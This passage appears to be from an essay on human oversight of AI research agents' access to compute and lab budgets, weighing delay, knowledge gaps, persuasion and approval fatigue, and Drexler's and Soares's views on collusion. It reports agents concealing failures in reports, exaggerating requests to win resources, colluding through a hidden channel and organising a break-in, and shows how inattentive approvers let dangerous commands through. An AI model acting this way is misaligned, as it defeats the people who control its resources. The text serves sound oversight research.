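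People could avoid most of this competition by giving every agent the same amount of compute or by drawing lots, but they would then learn less about which projects deserve it. The mayor could instead read the proposals and choose among them, as humans would in Drexler's open agency. That would take a few days for 150 proposals, and the agents would then be writing to persuade a person.

The mayor's main power is setting the size of the compute pool. The calls, the guest lists and the judges' instructions are all text, and Asaria and colleagues think the agents could one day learn to rewrite them, but rewriting text cannot give the agents more compute. A human who sets the size of the pool and reads nothing therefore has firm control over how much compute the agents use, but much less over what they use it for.

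## What weakens that division of work

Suppose the battery group leaves fundraising, purchasing and hiring to people. This can delay the project, for example when the agent needs more lithium sulfide on Tuesday but the laboratory manager is away until Monday. The manager also relies on the agent to find out what the project needs, may be swayed by how it asks, and may soon get more requests than anyone can read.

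### Delay

Let *h* be the share of a project's original time that went on work humans still do, and let *s* be how many times faster the agent does the rest. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

The work that humans keep limits how much a faster agent can speed up a project, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project used to take 100 weeks and the agent works 20 times faster than people did. If humans keep 20% of the work, they still need 20 weeks and the agent needs 4, so the project goes about 4.2 times faster. If they keep 5%, the project takes 9.75 weeks, which is about 10.3 times faster.

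| Share humans keep | Agent 2 times faster | Agent 20 times faster | Agent 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Reserving 5% of the work for humans barely slows a group whose agent is only twice as fast as they are. If the agent is 100 times faster, a rival that reserves no work for humans finishes in about a sixth of the time. Groups are therefore more tempted to cut the human share as agents get faster, even if humans work as quickly as before.

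Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, agrees, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. In Kwa's productivity models, a researcher's total output still more than doubles. *When AI builds itself* also warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

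Drexler claims that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, which amounts to saying that these decisions add very little to *h*. This is plausible, since if the battery group spends 4 of its 500 working days choosing between furnaces and X-ray time, an agent 20 times faster still speeds the project up about 17 times. But if people write a single grant proposal themselves, at the Australian average of 38 working days, that alone cuts the speedup to about 8 times. His claim therefore holds up well for deciding what to buy, but much less well for fundraising.

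Drexler also distinguishes three kinds of human involvement in research. Participation is acting inside the process, which can hold it up. Guidance is setting its goals, and monitoring is watching things like the flow of resources so that people can step in. Neither guidance nor monitoring has to slow the work. However, he makes this argument about basic AI research. Ordering a salt that gives off poisonous gas clearly has direct effects on the world, and he expects projects with such effects to need extensive human involvement.

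Part of the delay is also outside anyone's control. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for protected genomic data, and hiring among the things that take months. Suppose 15 of the battery group's 20 human weeks are spent waiting for the review panel, the supplier and the end of a technician's notice period. Giving the agent the other five weeks of work would raise the speed-up from 4.2 to only about 5.2, because it would still have to wait the same 15 weeks.

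People can also do their part in advance. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the same formula to chip design, points out that elapsed time depends on which tasks must wait for others. If the manager orders next quarter's powder while the agent is still analysing this quarter's cells, the order adds no delay.

The formula is also too strict if a project can make do with less of what humans provide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research a fixed number of people can achieve when they do a share *h* of the tasks themselves and have unlimited computing for the rest. This ceiling is 1 / *h*^(1/(1 − σ)) times what they could do without AI, where σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. With *h* at 20%, the ceiling is 5 when nothing can substitute for anything else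 (σ = 0), as in Amdahl's law, but 25 when σ is 0.5. An agent still needs the powder, but if it can run better simulations when X-ray time is short, it can achieve more than the table suggests.

### Knowledge

The manager who buys for the agent learns what it needs mostly from the agent itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek described a similar problem in 1945. He argued that a central planner could never run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances and can't pass most of that knowledge on.

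*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models this as a firm with a headquarters and two local managers. In one example, the firm is a chain of cafés, and each manager learns what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If managers can't pass that knowledge on, the firm does better when they own the ovens. Ownership gives them something to fall back on if negotiations with headquarters fail, so they have a reason to keep learning.

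The research agent knows the project best, but that doesn't by itself justify giving it control of the laboratory's budget. In the model, local ownership is better because it strengthens managers' incentives, and an agent doesn't need a stake in the furnace to go on studying electrolytes. Much of the agent's knowledge is also easy to pass on, unlike an experienced technician's sense of how a pellet feels just before it cracks. The agent can write down why it wants each item as often as anyone asks.

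In the model, central ownership tends to be better when knowledge can move. Headquarters should own everything if coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3α, where α is the share of that value the manager could produce alone. A software agent can't load a furnace, so its α for laboratory equipment is close to zero, and even a small gain from coordination justifies central ownership. The agent can use rented compute without help, so α is much higher there and the argument for human control has to be based on safety.

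Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also allow for limits on how much information anyone can process, and humans can process less than agents. An agent could explain a week's decisions in more pages than a manager could read in a month. The explanation might also be wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that agents sometimes misdescribe the reasons for their actions or write reports that conceal failures. They also cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan.

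The agent may also lack knowledge that the manager has, such as that one supplier's powder arrived damp twice or that the furnace runs hot on the left. Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded an AI laboratory company, told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that scientists should set an experiment's objectives, constraints and acceptable risks. Cong suggests adding a line to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This helps with unplanned actions, but it doesn't help the human judge whether an item listed in the protocol is necessary.

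The manager can test a request without understanding all the chemistry. If the agent asks for 50 grams, the manager can ask what it would do with 25. A vague answer suggests that the agent had little basis for the figure. A model from another developer could also estimate the need without seeing the agent's list. If the two estimates differed widely, it would be worth having a chemist spend an hour reviewing the request. These checks make a careless or inflated request easier to notice, though the manager still lacks the agent's knowledge.

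### Influence

An agent that isn't allowed to buy a furnace can still try to persuade the group to buy one. Drexler proposes scoring the agent only on the results expected *if* the group follows its advice, which removes one reason to exaggerate.

His method works less well when the adviser will use what it recommends. Suppose training rewards a research agent for its project's results, which score 10 with a new furnace and 6 without it. If the group buys the furnace with probability *a*, the agent's expected score is 6 + 4*a*. If the agent exaggerates and raises *a* from 40% to 80%, its expected score rises from 7.6 to 9.2. Scoring the recommendation carefully doesn't remove this incentive if the project's results also count. One way to avoid the problem is to have a separate model write the requests and never score that model on how the project turns out.

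It is still uncertain how easily AI-written requests sway people. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) studied how well experts judge research ideas on paper. Reviewers had already scored ideas for language-processing research, some from human experts and some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 43 researchers then spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and new reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

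| Average overall score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from human experts | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Ideas from Claude | 5.4 | 3.4 |

With only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be chance. But the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further, so reviewers had overrated them more. The model is old, and newer ones may have better ideas. The result is more worrying as evidence about the reviewers, who were experts in the field and were under no deadline to award money. A laboratory manager reviewing requests for X-ray time must also judge ideas before seeing results, usually with less expertise.

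Readers do learn to discount polished writing, but that also leaves them with less to judge by. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short contracts and send a written proposal. Before language models, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers were right to value tailoring, because it predicted who would finish the job. Once models could write the proposals, tailoring stopped predicting this, and employers became much less willing to pay extra for it.

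Employers had little else to judge workers by. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible traits, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. In their simulation of a market without informative proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Similarly, a manager who learns to ignore an agent's eloquence could end up ignoring its good reasons too.

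Some evidence suggests that polish alone doesn't persuade. In the experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), help from language models improved cover letters but didn't bring applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. The negotiation studies support this too, since their models often failed to get good terms even when they understood the other side.

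Research funders may be easier to impress. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay based on experience of the funding system, argues that evaluators still reward polish even though it is no longer a sign of serious preparation. Reviewers are also not very consistent. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is often little correlation between the scores they give the same applications.

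Some checks don't depend on how well a request is written. Before each large purchase, the battery group could have the agent write down what it expects the item to make possible, then review the forecast six months later. Si and colleagues did roughly this with research ideas. It is slow, but an agent that keeps promising too much will leave a record of it.

Another model can catch some problems sooner. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted flaws in six British grant proposals and had language models review them. Reading section by section worked best, while a simulated panel of experts did no better than one quick reading. The models readily spotted proposals that no longer fitted the funding call but mostly missed unclear writing. They also commented more on compliance than on whether the research was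 worth doing. Such a model could help the manager with the paperwork, but the group would still have to judge the science.

### Volume

Even an honest, well-informed agent can overload its supervisor with decisions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a project as a long series of decisions, some of which an agent can't make without human input. If a person has to settle one decision in 20, a project with 1,000 decisions needs 50 answers and one with 10,000 needs 500. Better agents lower the fraction, but the person's work still grows with the project unless the fraction reaches zero. Liang admits that this follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. But they describe purchasing fairly well, because a laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments will probably place many more orders.

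People who must approve many actions soon stop checking them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the figure does not by itself show that users are careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

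An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reported this while explaining why it wanted to make that check the default. The testers also weren't working on code they cared about, and people spending their own grant would probably pay more attention. But the decline within a session is hard to explain by indifference alone, and a manager who signs fifty orders a day could easily become less attentive too.

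*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that weak human review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A purchase order has the same fault if it gives a catalogue number but not the grade of the powder.

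A record of past approvals can also mislead. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against taking repeated approval to mean that someone wants the same decision made for them in future. A university would make this mistake if it raised its agent's spending limit because the manager had never refused an order.

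Mitchell and colleagues connect this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to an older problem with automatic control systems. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when it fails. A manager who has approved an agent's orders for two years may no longer be able to choose a grade of lithium sulfide without help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who do the checking, training them to recognise fatigue, and making sure they keep up their skills.

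*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may be saving their attention for moments that seem to need it, rather than becoming careless.

Agents competing for a shared budget can produce a flood of requests that no one planned. In Research City, where AI researchers apply for grants of compute, Asaria and colleagues report that one small call drew close to a hundred proposals. Human scientists write fewer because each proposal takes them weeks, while an agent can write one quickly. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting how many each laboratory can send, or sorting them roughly before the full review, but have not yet chosen among these. NIH similarly limits human scientists to six applications a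 year.

A fee deters an agent from submitting a weak proposal only if the agent pays it and can tell that the proposal is weak. A limit on proposals makes each laboratory choose its best ideas, but it allows a laboratory with ten good ideas no more proposals than a laboratory with none. A quick sort leaves much of the decision to the person or system that does the sorting.

A single laboratory would do better to ask people for fewer and larger decisions. Users who approved 97% of Claude's individual requests rejected 39% of its plans. Some probably just wanted a different plan, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they caught, but they were evidently reading the plans. The battery group could approve a quarterly plan with a budget and a list of suppliers, and let small orders within it go through without separate approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction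 Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that already work like this. It also warns that always allowing a type of action reduces fatigue by quietly widening what the agent can do, so the plan should have an end date.

Approving plans also reduces *h*, which eases delay. But a group can reduce *h* just as much by reading less carefully, and its speed figures would not show which it had done.

### Soares's objection

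Nate Soares doubts that dividing the work could succeed even if people supervised it well. In a 2022 post about several plans for making AI safe, he wrote an imaginary conversation with Drexler, and cautioned that it might misrepresent the real Drexler. If developers split AI into separate services, Soares expects that either the services will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem. He also expects undivided systems to pull ahead and cause a catastrophe before people using divided ones can prevent it.

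Today's research agents don't seem too weak for their work. The agents in the Yokohama laboratory proved a theorem and tested it on a diamond, using equipment and money that people had supplied. But Soares had far harder tasks in mind, such as stopping anyone from building a dangerous AI, and no laboratory result is comparable to that.

The other outcome is closer to the battery group's position, because a research agent that loses its payment card keeps its skill at explaining and defending requests.

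Drexler replied that Soares had confused the services model with a separate argument about collusion. Drexler does not assume that the services must be limited in intelligence. He claims that collusion among very intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are natural to arrange, such as using many systems and deliberately making them different. He notes that large human conspiracies tend to suffer from defectors.

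He also disputes the claim that systems of the kind Soares calls weak could achieve little. He thinks they could excel at engineering design, strategic planning and exercises in which one team attacks another's plans, as long as each task has limits on time and resources. People could use them to build strong defences before any dangerous system appeared. His answer to the fear of an AI that acquires resources therefore relies on people, with AI's help, gathering very large physical resources first and restricting what a later adversary could get.

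The evidence on collusion partly supports both sides. Within days, the OpenAI agents that organised their own break-in had cryptographic signatures and rules for vetoing actions, but they also shared a hidden channel, which Drexler's conditions are meant to rule out. Asaria and colleagues cite research on simulated markets in which an enforced system of rules cut severe collusion among language-model agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Merely instructing the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. Asaria and colleagues also cite a study in which pricing agents that could communicate only through their prices still charged more than a competitive market would allow.

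Collusion therefore looks easier to disrupt when something outside the agents enforces the separation than when they only have instructions. In the battery group, a critic from a different developer and a payment system that no agent can alter would do more to prevent collusion than a line in each agent's instructions.

### Approval without persuasion

An agent that gets something it shouldn't have isn't necessarily dangerously good at acquiring resources, because people may approve requests without checking them carefully. In Anthropic's test, 86% of the testers let the dangerous command through, even though it came with no argument, flattery or false explanation. A tired manager might similarly approve many order forms that a program had filled in at random.

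Delay has even less to do with skill. A group in a hurry may give its agent a payment card because the manager is slow, whether or not the agent can tell a good supplier from a bad one. The knowledge problem does come from the agent's ability, but mainly its ability at research, because the manager relies on its understanding of electrolytes. All of this weakens the safeguard without supporting premise 3, that obtaining resources takes real skill. If anything, getting resources from an inattentive supervisor takes less skill than getting them from a review panel.

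Influence is different, because a more persuasive agent would get more. A laboratory could measure this by sending its manager comparable requests in two forms, some in the agent's own words and some as a bare list of items, quantities and prices. If the manager approved both equally often, the agent's writing would not be the reason for the approvals. If the agent's own wording won more approvals even for items the project didn't need, its persuasiveness would be a concern. Sending fewer requests helps a tired manager, but it may not limit a persuasive agent, which may need to send only one.
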